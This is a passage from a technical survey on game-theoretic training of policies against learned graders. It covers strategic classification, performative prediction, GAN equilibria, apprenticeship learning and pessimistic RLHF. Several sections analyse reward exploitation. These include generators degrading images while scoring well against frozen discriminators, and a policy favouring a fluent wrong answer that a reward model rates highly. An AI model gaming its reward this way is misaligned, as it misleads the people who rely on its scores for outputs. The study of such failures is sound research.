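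Preparing for an adversary can also make a filter perform worse on unaltered email. In a controlled test on one collection, ordinary logistic regression had an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) of 0.957 on unaltered email and 0.912 when simulated senders played their equilibrium strategy. The Nash filter scored 0.924 on unaltered email and 0.925 against the simulated senders.

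### Published rules and the applicants who study them

People who apply to banks and universities often know the rules used to judge them. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt and colleagues, models this as a Stackelberg game. The designer, called Jury, publishes a classifier f, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The subject, called Contestant, has features x, can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and picks the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). Jury's payoff is the share of subjects whom f classifies correctly after they change their features.

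Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and those with at least 60 are qualified. Applicants can buy extra points through coaching that teaches them nothing, and each point costs a tenth of what admission is worth to them, so they will buy up to 10. If the university publishes a threshold of 60, applicants between 50 and 60 buy enough points to get in, and the university wrongly admits 10% of all applicants. If it publishes 70, applicants between 60 and 70 buy enough points to get in, those below 60 would have to pay more than admission is worth to them, and the university makes no errors. But the qualified applicants between 60 and 70 have to pay for coaching to get the places they deserve.

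A university that refits its threshold to each year's applicants, one point at a time, stops short of 70. At 60, it sees a crowd of unqualified applicants with exactly 60 points and raises the threshold to 61. This continues up to 65, where half the crowd is qualified applicants who started between 60 and 65 and the other half is unqualified. Raising the threshold again would reject both halves, so it would not reduce errors on that year's scores. The university stays at 65 and wrongly admits 5% of applicants. Every threshold from 65 to 70 is stable in this sense, so retraining from below stops at 65.

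*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) measures this kind of loss with *Stackelberg regret*, which is the designer's average loss minus the average loss the best fixed classifier would have had if subjects had responded to it instead. At a threshold of 65, Stackelberg regret is 5 percentage points, while ordinary regret is zero because no other threshold does better on the scores submitted.

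Hardt and colleagues proved that the leader's problem of finding the best classifier to publish is NP-hard in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) recounts. For a natural class of cost functions, though, they showed that the leader can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff, even with only a sample of labeled examples. Their model assumes that subjects know the classifier exactly. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the leader keeps the classifier secret and subjects must estimate it from data, which weakens the leader's position as a player whose commitment the follower can see.

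### Gaming and improvement

In the admissions example, coaching is gaming because it raises an applicant's score without making them better qualified. If applicants instead gained the same points through study that made them better qualified, the change would be improvement. A threshold of 60 would then lead everyone between 50 and 60 to study until they qualified, and the university would correctly admit half of all applicants. A threshold of 70 would also produce no errors, but applicants below 60 would give up, and only 40% would get in.

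The best rule therefore depends on how a change in features affects the true label, which cannot be determined from the submitted scores because they are identical in the two cases. Credit scoring has the same difficulty. Opening many credit cards to raise a score does not make an applicant more likely to repay a loan, but paying off old debts may well do so.

### Retraining compared with anticipation

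Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, described the whole family of problems without modeling anyone's motives. A designer deploys a model with parameters θ, and the world responds with data from a distribution D(θ). As the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out, the theory replaces assumptions about subjects' utilities with assumptions about how smoothly the data respond. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, there are two natural solutions:

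- θ is *performatively stable* if it minimizes the average loss on D(θ), with that distribution held fixed.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes the average loss when D(θ) changes along with θ.

Stability resembles a Nash equilibrium because the model is a best response to data that are the world's response to the model. The optimum is the Stackelberg solution with the designer as leader.

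Take the loss θ²/2 − zθ, and let the mean of z be 1 + θ/4. With the data held fixed, the best θ equals the mean of z, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + θ/4. Starting from 0, the values are 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on, approaching 4/3. A designer who anticipates the response instead substitutes the mean into the loss:

θ²/2 − (1 + θ/4)θ = θ²/4 − θ

This is smallest at θ = 2.

| | θ | Mean of z | Expected loss | Designer's deviation gain |
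|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 4/3 | 4/3 | −8/9, about −0.89 | 0 |
| Optimum | 2 | 3/2 | −1 | 1/8 |

Retraining moves away from the optimum because the deviation gain there is positive. With the data held fixed at a mean of 1.5, changing θ from 2 to 1.5 appears to lower the loss from −1 to −1.125. Once the data shift in response to the new θ, the loss is −0.94, which is higher than the original −1.

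Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola) and the data change little enough when the model changes. In the example, each round cuts the distance to 4/3 by a factor of four. If the mean were 1 + 2θ instead, retraining from 0 would give 1, 3, 7 and 15, and would never converge. They also showed that stable points and optima lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data change too sharply. Retraining can then be a reasonable substitute for anticipating how the data will respond, and it doesn't require a model of that response.

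### The slower player leads

All of this assumes that the designer leads and the subjects respond immediately. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), leadership depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it, and the provider leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their templates once a week, a template's success depends on how the filter changes in response. A sensible spammer then anticipates that change when choosing a template, and so becomes the leader.

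In one model, a classifier's designer and its subjects update at different speeds. After each update by the slower player, the faster player makes enough updates to come close to its best response. Under suitable conditions on the losses and learning methods, play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the slower player. A designer with enough data and computing power can therefore choose whether to lead or follow by choosing how often to retrain the classifier.

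A designer who retrains quickly lets the subjects lead, but may be better off as a result. Zrnic and colleagues studied logistic regression in which subjects want a high predicted outcome and can manipulate their features but not their true labels. In this setting, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the subjects lead.

The admissions example suggests how this can happen. Suppose coaching raises every applicant's score by five points. A fixed threshold lets more of them in, but a threshold refitted to the new scores rises by five points, so coaching doesn't change who gets in. Applicants who foresee this don't pay for coaching, and the university sees their uncoached scores. The argument only works if applicants act together, since one applicant's coaching would not move the threshold. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as one player. With other losses, either side may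 prefer to lead or to follow.

### Policies differ in who supplies the labels

A language-model policy fits some of these assumptions better than a crowd of applicants does, since it is a single player. The senders' penalty for altering email plays the same role as the KL penalty, with ρ_S in place of β. Gaming and improvement also have direct counterparts, because a policy can raise its score with a response that only looks better or with one that is better.

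The designers in these models can often get true labels for the adapted data, which the trainers of a policy often lack. A disguised spam email is still spam, and a person who reads it can usually tell. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. For email, Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_S from the most recent messages in their training data, but found that its value had almost no effect on performance on those messages. They concluded that ρ_S is difficult to estimate without labeled email from after the senders have adapted, or some other knowledge of the senders.

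When a policy adapts to a reward model, annotators judge its new responses, and a response that misleads the reward model may mislead them too. In the earlier example of the fluent wrong answer, the reward model is already at a stable point, because if the same annotators compared the two answers again, the scores would not change.

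## Generative adversarial networks: what their equilibria guarantee, from 2014

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The *generator* turns random noise into samples, such as images of faces. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of generated and real samples and estimates the probability that each one is real. A GAN is the closest well-studied case of a policy trained against a learned grader, with the generator as the policy and the discriminator as the grader. The labels used to train the discriminator are always correct, whereas annotators can mislabel a policy's responses. True utility also has a precise meaning in a GAN. It is how closely the distribution of the generator's samples matches that of the real data.

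### The 2014 theorem

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate for a sample x. The networks play a zero-sum game in which the discriminator maximizes, and the generator minimizes,

V = E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

Suppose x has probability p(x) in the real data and g(x) in the generator's output. It then contributes p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, and this is highest at

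D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

That is the discriminator's best response. Substituting it into V gives the payoff the generator faces once the discriminator has responded:

max over D of V = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, g)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences of p and of g from an even mixture of the two. It is zero if p and g are the same distribution and positive otherwise. The generator therefore does best by matching the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator's best response is then p/(p + p), or 1/2.

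Suppose half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, and a generator makes flawless images but draws cats 80% of the time. The best discriminator gives each cat 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8), or 0.38, and each dog 0.71. V is −1.28, above its minimum of −log 4, or −1.39. The generator can lower V by drawing more dogs, and this incentive disappears only at an even split, where every image gets 1/2.

The theorem assumes that the networks can represent any function and that V averages over the true data distribution rather than a finite sample. In their convergence proof, Goodfellow and colleagues also let the discriminator reach its best response before each small change to the generator, which makes the generator a Stackelberg leader. But *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) applies a minimax theorem to GANs whose players choose distributions and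 functions directly, and in these games V has the same value whichever player moves first.

### The grader at equilibrium is uninformative

The theorem's guarantee covers only the generator. The discriminator ends up giving every real sample the same score, so it cannot rank them. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that D equals 1/2 "everywhere", but *A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) states the result only for samples that occur in the data. Once the generator matches the data, V doesn't depend on the scores D gives to other samples, so D could give a nonsense image 0.9 without lowering its own payoff. This outcome is a legitimate solution if the generator leads, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the generator would gain by switching to the nonsense image.

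If the discriminator leads, it can do no better than commit to outputting 1/2 for every image. V is then −log 4 for any generator, so the generator gains nothing by matching the data.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the game to one number per player. Every real sample is 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator scores a sample x as ψx, where a high score marks it as fake. In one version, the payoff is ψθ, and the discriminator chooses ψ to maximize it while the generator chooses θ to minimize it. We restrict both numbers to between −1 and 1.

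If the generator leads, the discriminator responds with a slope of 1 or −1, matching the sign of θ, so the payoff is |θ|. The generator therefore commits to θ = 0, which matches the data, and every slope is then a best response. If the discriminator leads, the generator moves as far as it can toward lower scores, so the payoff is −|ψ|. The discriminator therefore commits to ψ = 0, and every θ is then a best response.

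| Solution | Generator's θ | Discriminator's ψ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator leads | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Discriminator leads | anything from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of moves doesn't change the payoff, but it determines which player's strategy the solution specifies. The leader gains nothing if the follower breaks ties in its favor, because responses that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader. The grader gained by leading in the inspection game because its interests partly overlapped with the policy's, but there is no such overlap in a zero-sum game.

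Mescheder and colleagues also show that ordinary gradient training never reaches the equilibrium of this small game. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the pair circles the origin. The discriminator's slope is steepest just as the generator's samples match the data, which pushes the generator past them. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), which presents R3GAN, a modern GAN, finds that training also circles with a newer loss unless the designers add a regularizing penalty. This loss compares a generated sample with a real one, much as a Bradley-Terry model compares two responses.

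A penalty on the discriminator's slope works by changing the game. With the payoff ψθ − ψ²/2, the discriminator's best response is ψ = θ, so it now has only one best response when the generator is at 0. Gradient training then spirals in to θ = ψ = 0. But if the discriminator leads the penalized game, it still commits to ψ = 0, which leaves θ undetermined.

### Freezing the discriminator and reusing it as a reward

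The theory suggests caution about reusing a trained discriminator as the reward model for another policy. An ideal equilibrium discriminator gives all realistic samples the same score, and a policy trained on a constant score with a KL penalty stays at its reference policy. The discriminator's scores may also be wrong on samples that the generator has stopped producing, in ways that a new policy can exploit.

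Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, trained three standard kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator updates each. They then froze each discriminator and kept training its generator against it for 10,000 more updates. In all six cases, the generator's objective improved rapidly while its images completely lost their quality.

This is reward exploitation in the AI safety sense. Moments earlier, the same discriminators had supported good training by adapting to each new fault, which kept the generators near the data. A discriminator trained this way is fitted to its generator's recent mistakes, and its scores on unfamiliar ones can be arbitrary. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 against training the generator for long without updating the discriminator, although the failure they described was a generator that maps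 too many noise inputs to the same output.

The generator in the experiment improved its objective against the frozen discriminator, which would be impossible at a Nash equilibrium. Training had therefore not reached one, even though the networks produced good images.

### Graders of limited capacity

In practice, a discriminator has finitely many parameters and trains on finitely many real samples. If its capacity were unlimited, it could recognize every training image and reject everything else, so the best generator would memorize the training set. Limited capacity prevents this but weakens the guarantee in another way.

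Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked how varied a generator's output must be to fool every discriminator with p parameters. The answer depends on ε, the largest advantage that any such discriminator may have in telling generated samples from real ones. Apart from constants that depend on the networks and the payoff, a generator needs only about

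m = p log(p/ε) / ε²

different images. With high probability, m images drawn at random from the real distribution are enough, and the generator can repeat them forever. Giving the discriminator more real images to train on doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit.

A simpler calculation shows why. For a fixed discriminator with outputs between 0 and 1, the average output on m random real images differs from the average on all real images by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With N discriminators, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most N times as large. For a million discriminators and ε = 0.05, this bound falls below 1 at about 2,900 images, so some set of about 2,900 images must keep the two averages within 0.05 of each other for every discriminator. The discriminators that a network with p parameters can represent are approximated by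 a finite list whose length grows roughly exponentially with p. The number of images needed grows with the logarithm of that length, so it is roughly proportional to p.

Arora and colleagues show that if a single generator can be made to output nearly any one image, then a uniform mixture of about p log(p/ε)/ε² such generators, paired with a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, is an approximate equilibrium. The generator gains nothing by deviating, because the discriminator gives every image the same output, and the discriminator can gain at most ε. The mixture may still cover only a small part of the data distribution.

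This was a possibility in theory, and Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for it in practice. Their test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that among only 23 people two probably share a birthday. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a batch of roughly √N is likely to contain a duplicate. The test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
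2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If batches of size s often contain duplicates, the generator has about s² different outputs. Arora and Zhang applied the test to DCGAN, a GAN they had trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests fewer than 400², or 160,000, different faces. If all faces are equally likely, the exact formula gives about 115,000. ALI, a different design, produced duplicates this often only in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. On small images of ten kinds of object, the best GAN of the time produced duplicates in batches of 50 cars or 50 frogs.

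The duplicates were not copies of training images, so memorization doesn't explain them. Diversity also grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before leveling off, as the theory suggested, but Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test. The method can underestimate variety when a generator produces a few images very often and a huge number of others rarely, though they would count that imbalance as a failure too.

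For a policy and its grader, "unexploitable" at such an equilibrium means only that no grader of a given class can detect a difference. The theorem concerns variety rather than quality, since every image in the undetectable collection is real. A policy in the same position would give good answers, but from a small stock. The definition of the equilibrium also doesn't protect against bad answers that every grader in the class mistakes for good ones.

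### Games without a Nash equilibrium

Limited capacity can also leave a GAN with no Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this for several kinds of GAN when the data follow a normal distribution wider than any the generator can produce.

Let the real data be numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The generator takes standard normal noise z and outputs wz + u, where w can be at most 1 in size and u is free. The networks play the Wasserstein version of the game:

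V = E_real[D(x)] − E_generated[D(x)]

D can be any function whose slope stays between -1 and 1. For a given generator, the maximum of V over D is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the generated numbers must move for their distribution to match that of the data. The generator minimizes this distance at 0.80 by choosing w = 1 and u = 0. The discriminator's best response is then D(x) = |x|, up to an added constant, because the data are more spread out than the generated numbers.

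But if the discriminator stays at |x|, the generator can do better by moving all its numbers away from zero:

| Generator | Average score of real data | Average score of generated data | V | True distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| u = 3 | 1.60 | 3.00 | −1.40 | 3.00 |

The shifted numbers score higher than the real data, even though they have moved much further from it. In a zero-sum game, any Nash equilibrium would have to include the generator's best commitment, u = 0. But the discriminator has only one best response to u = 0, and the generator can improve its score against that response by deviating, so no equilibrium exists. The Stackelberg solution with the generator as leader does exist, because if the generator moved to u = 3, the discriminator would change its response and the generator would do worse.

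This argument covers only pure strategies. If the generator could draw u from a normal distribution with variance 3, its output would have a variance of 1 + 3 = 4 and match the data exactly, and it and a constant discriminator would form a Nash equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that a Nash equilibrium does exist in the Wasserstein games when the generator's output must be wider than the data rather than narrower.

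They propose a solution between Nash and Stackelberg, the *proximal equilibrium*. It is a Nash equilibrium of a new game with the payoff

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − λ‖D′ − D‖²]

In a proximal equilibrium, the discriminator can adjust from D to D′ after seeing the generator's move, but its objective includes a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the size of the adjustment. As *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains, a very large λ rules out any adjustment and gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, while λ near zero allows a full response and gives the Stackelberg equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN is part of a proximal equilibrium. For a policy and its grader, λ would describe how far the grader can change before the policy benefits from a flaw.

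### Local minimax points

Neural networks are trained by small changes to their weights, so in practice the relevant solutions are local. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that most earlier work looked for the wrong kind of local solution. It looked for local Nash equilibria, although in the standard form of a GAN the generator moves first and the discriminator second.

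Let one player choose x to minimize f(x, y) and the other choose y to maximize it. For all x and y close enough to a point (x\*, y\*), that point satisfies

- f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) if it is a *local Nash equilibrium*
- f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ near y\* of f(x, y′) if it is a *local minimax point*

Both definitions require y\* to be a local best response to x\*. A local Nash equilibrium also requires x\* to be locally optimal while y stays fixed at y\*, whereas a local minimax point requires x\* to be locally optimal when y can adjust to the change in x. The permitted adjustment must shrink to zero along with the change in x. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse does not hold.

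Their example is f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0). With y held at 0, the payoff is −x², so the minimizing player gains by moving in either direction and the point isn't a local Nash equilibrium. If the maximizing player responds, its best choice is y = 5x/2, and the payoff becomes

−x² + 25x²/2 − 25x²/4 = 21x²/4

The payoff after the other player responds is lowest at x = 0, so the point is a local minimax point. Moving to x = 0.1 lowers the payoff to −0.01 before the response, but the response raises it to 0.0525.

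Gradient training spirals in to (0, 0) if the maximizing player learns faster, circles it indefinitely if both players learn at the same speed, and spirals away if the maximizing player learns more slowly. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the second player's speed relative to the first increases without limit, the stable points of gradient training become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. The slower player leads here, just as the designer of a rarely updated spam filter leads the spammers.

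A game with payoff sin(x + y) has no pure Nash equilibrium, local or global, because whichever player moves last can set the sum to the value it wants. The payoff is 1 if the minimizing player goes first and −1 if it goes second. When the payoff f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets, a global Stackelberg solution always exists, but local minimax points may not.

### Where trained networks settle

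In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues measured which kind of point GANs reach in practice. They trained two common types of GAN on a mixture of two normal distributions, handwritten digits and small color photographs. At the best-performing point of each run, they examined how each network's loss curved in different directions.

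At a local Nash equilibrium, no small change to the generator's weights can lower its loss while the discriminator stays fixed, so the loss cannot curve downward in any direction. The researchers computed only the strongest curvatures, but one clearly negative value rules out a local Nash equilibrium. They found such values for the generator in every setting, even though the networks performed well. Most of the points were still stable under joint training, so both networks would return to them after a small disturbance.

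A generator can stay at such a point because the discriminator moves too. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle. The ball rolls off a fixed saddle, but if the saddle rotates fast enough, the downhill direction soon becomes uphill and the ball stays near the center. This stability requires the discriminator to keep moving, which is consistent with the collapse that Farnia and Ozdaglar saw after freezing it.

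A point that is not a Nash equilibrium may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium either. For one type of GAN trained on the photographs, small changes to the discriminator could also have lowered its loss, so it was not at even a local best response. That point is therefore neither a Nash equilibrium nor a Stackelberg equilibrium with the generator as leader, and neither concept explains why the GAN produced good images.

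Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, designed a training method that seeks Stackelberg solutions directly. It also applies to general-sum games, which matters because many practical GANs modify one player's loss and are no longer exactly zero-sum. The follower takes ordinary gradient steps. The leader uses a gradient that includes the follower's expected response. If the leader's cost is f₁(x, y) and the follower's best response is y = r(x), that gradient is

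∂f₁/∂x + (∂f₁/∂y) · r′(x)

In the example from Jin and colleagues, r(x) = 5x/2 and the formula gives

(−2x + 5y) + (5x − 2y) · 5/2 = 10.5x

The terms in y cancel, so x moves directly toward 0 instead of circling. Fiez and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games the only stable points of this method are local Stackelberg equilibria. In their GAN experiments, ordinary simultaneous training also sometimes converged to points that were Stackelberg but not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well there.

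These measurements suggest that deviation gain is a poor test of whether a co-trained policy performs well. A generator can perform well and still have a positive deviation gain against its current discriminator, because the discriminator's next response would eliminate that gain. Once developers stop updating the grader, the policy can deviate and keep the gain.

### A supply of real data

All of these guarantees rely on the discriminator's access to real data. In Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm, every discriminator update uses a new batch of real samples alongside the generated ones, so the discriminator can still compare the generator's output with examples of what the designers want as the generator changes.

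A reward model is often trained without samples of ideal behavior. Its data are annotators' choices between responses, and for a difficult prompt those responses may not include the ideal one. Developers who have demonstrations can train a discriminator on them, as in adversarial imitation learning, but the equilibrium policy then reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes as well as their skill.

In the example of the fluent wrong answer, if developers had samples of ideal behavior for the prompt, every sample would be the correct response A. The wrong response B would have p(B) = 0, so the best discriminator would give it 0/(0 + g(B)) = 0 however often the policy produced it. But the reward model is trained only on the choices of annotators, who preferred B three times in four, so it scores B above A.

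## Should the reward model be the policy's opponent? From apprenticeship learning to 2026

A GAN's discriminator gains exactly what the generator loses, and real data ties its judgments to something outside the game. Developers who train a reward model alongside a policy have to choose the reward model's payoff themselves. They can make it the opposite of the policy's payoff, make it the same as the policy's, or base it on the reward model's accuracy on labeled data.

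### Three payoffs for a grader

Suppose the grader can give each response any score from −1 to 1, and the policy's payoff is its average score. If the grader's payoff is the negative of this, its best strategy is to score every response −1. The policy then gets the same score whatever it writes, so it learns nothing.

If the grader shares the policy's payoff, it can give every response a score of 1, and the policy again learns nothing. This game also has equilibria in which bad behavior persists. Suppose the policy always gives the fluent wrong answer from the earlier example, and the grader scores that answer 1 and the correct answer −1. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The grader already has the highest possible payoff, and its low score for the correct answer doesn't reduce that payoff because the policy never gives that answer.

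A grader rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to distinguish between responses. The game is then general-sum, since the policy is rewarded for high scores and the grader for accurate ones. But accuracy here means only agreement with the labels, which may favor a fluent wrong answer.

A reward model that acts as the policy's opponent can be useful if its payoff depends partly on something it can't change, such as an expert's behavior. One option is to set the payoff to the average score of the expert's behavior minus the average score of the policy's. Lowering every score equally doesn't increase this payoff, so the reward model has to find a way in which the policy differs from the expert.

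### An apprentice that can beat its expert

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned this idea into a zero-sum game. An apprentice observes an expert but doesn't know the true reward. It does know k features of each situation, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. The apprentice chooses a policy, possibly a random mixture of several, and an adversary chooses the weights. The value of the game is

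v\* = max over policies π of min over weights w of Σ wᵢ [μᵢ(π) − μᵢ(expert)]

Here μᵢ is the expected total of feature i over time, with later steps counting for less. By the minimax theorem, the value is the same if the adversary moves first. The apprentice then knows the weights and can choose an optimal policy for them, which is at least as good as the expert's. So v\* is never negative, and an apprentice that solves the game does at least as well as the expert under the true reward.

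It can also do better. Suppose the features of an answer are correctness and readability, and the apprentice has two policies to choose from besides copying the expert:

| Policy | Gain in correctness | Gain in readability | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bold | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Careful five times in six, bold otherwise | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The mixture beats the expert by 0.15 whatever the true weights are. An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng instead matched the expert's feature totals. Syed and Schapire point out that this keeps the apprentice's performance close to the expert's, even when the expert does badly.

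Their algorithm alternates between finding a good policy for the current weights and shifting weight toward the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. At the end, it returns an even mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The guarantee depends on designers getting the direction of each feature right. If they list length as a good feature when true utility falls with length, padding can count as an improvement. More generally, if the best weighted sum of the features misses the true reward by up to e at each step, and rewards t steps ahead are discounted by γᵗ, the error in a policy's total value can reach e/(1 − γ). This error can affect the values of both the apprentice and the expert, so the guarantee weakens by 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step weakens the guarantee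 by 2 points of total value.

### Adversarial imitation and its ceiling

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the adversary choose from a much larger set of rewards. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator to tell the policy's actions from the expert's and rewards the policy for actions the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the discriminator's objective, which is the GAN payoff with the expert's actions in place of real data and the policy's in place of generated samples. The policy minimizes the same quantity, minus a bonus for randomness. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the result as minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's *occupancy measures*, minus that bonus. An occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action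 in each situation, again with later steps discounted. For a language model that gives a single response to a prompt, it is the set of response probabilities.

Ho and Ermon also prove that if the adversary can choose any reward function without a regularization penalty, the policy ends up with exactly the expert's occupancy measure, because the adversary can penalize any difference. If the policy does something more often than the expert, the adversary lowers the reward for it.

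This limits exploitation because a trick that no demonstrator used stands out. It also holds back a policy that is better than its demonstrators, because an excellent answer that none of them thought of gets 0, the same as an exploit. Such a policy can even gain by copying their mistakes. Suppose the demonstrators answer a question correctly 70% of the time and make a particular mistake 30% of the time, while the policy is always correct. The best discriminator gives a correct answer 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 0.41, and gives the mistake 0.3/(0.3 + 0), or 1. Apart from the bonus for randomness, the incentive to make the mistake disappears only when the policy makes it 30% of the time.

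The two games differ in which rewards the adversary may choose. In Syed and Schapire's set, the reward never decreases as correctness increases, so the apprentice can safely become more correct. GAIL's adversary can also choose a reward for being wrong. A smaller set leaves more room for improvement, but Ho and Ermon warn that the policy may fail to imitate the expert if no reward in the set explains the expert's behavior.

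The order of moves doesn't affect the value of either game under the theory's assumptions, but it can matter in practice. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* suggests letting the judge choose its classifier before a human demonstrates the task. The demonstrator can then inspect that one classifier instead of considering every classifier the judge might learn.

### What pessimism guarantees

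An adversary can also protect a policy when there is no expert to imitate. Let 𝓡 be a set of reward functions that might be true. The policy maximizes its average reward under the least favorable member of the set:

v = max over π of min over r in 𝓡 of E_π[r]

Let π\* be the policy that achieves this maximum. If the true reward r\* is in 𝓡, then

E_π\*[r\*] ≥ min over r in 𝓡 of E_π\*[r] = v

The inequality holds because no member of a set is below the set's minimum. The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set, but it requires no assumption about how likely each reward is. Syed and Schapire also describe this version of their game, with the expert's feature totals set to zero.

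Suppose a policy can give a safe response worth 1 or a doubtful response worth either 3 or −2. If it gives the doubtful response with probability q, its average reward is 1 + 2q in the favorable case and 1 − 3q in the unfavorable one. The lower average is highest at q = 0, so the policy always gives the safe response and v = 1.

Without the unfavorable reward in the set, the policy always gives the doubtful response, and its calculated payoff is 3. If the removed reward was the true one, the policy actually gets −2, which is reward exploitation even though the policy solved the game perfectly.

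Pessimism also has a drawback, because the safe policy gives up 2 if the doubtful response really is worth 3. A policy that maximized its average payoff would choose the doubtful response whenever that response had more than a 60% chance of being worth 3.

The guarantee also holds only if the policy plays its own solution to the game, whichever side leads. If the adversary leads by committing to the favorable reward 60% of the time, the game's value is still 1, but both responses give the policy an average reward of 1. If the policy breaks this tie by choosing the doubtful response, it can still receive −2. The policy chooses the safe response in a Nash equilibrium or when it leads.

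### Comparisons need a baseline

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a pessimistic policy's choice can depend on an arbitrary constant in a reward fitted to them. Adding 10 to both values of the unfavorable reward above leaves its fit to the comparisons unchanged, but raises the policy's average under it to 11 − 3q, which is always more than the 1 + 2q it gets under the favorable reward. The minimum is then 1 + 2q, so the pessimistic policy switches to the doubtful response.

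Subtracting the average score of a fixed baseline policy removes the problem, since any constant cancels. The policy then maximizes its worst-case *improvement* over the baseline. The maximum can't be negative, because the policy could copy the baseline and improve by zero. If the true reward is in the set, the trained policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

The policy's behavior then depends on the baseline. If the baseline always gives the safe response, the improvements under the two rewards are 2q and −3q, and the policy always gives the safe response too. If the baseline gives each response half the time, the improvements are 2q − 1 and 1.5 − 3q. The worse of these is highest at q = 0.5, so the policy also gives the doubtful response half the time. This meets the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline, but if the unfavorable reward is true, the policy's average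 reward is −0.5.

### Pessimistic training for language models

A version of this game for RLHF needs no sharp boundary around the set of plausible rewards. Let L(r) be the reward model's prediction error on the annotators' comparisons. The policy and the reward model play

max over π of min over r of { E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + c · L(r) }

where E_b is the average over the baseline's responses. The reward model tries to make the policy look bad compared with the baseline, but pays a price, set by c, if it contradicts the comparisons. The game is zero-sum, and the comparisons and the baseline anchor the grader.

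Under suitable conditions, the order of moves can be reversed without changing the solution. The policy's best response to r then weights each reference probability by exp(r/β), so r equals β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the first three terms leaves

−β · E_b[log π] + terms that do not depend on π

That is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Zhihan Liu and colleagues pointed this out in 2024, calling the loss an implicit adversarial regularizer. Developers can therefore play the game without training an explicit adversary, by training the policy on the comparisons and adding an imitation term.

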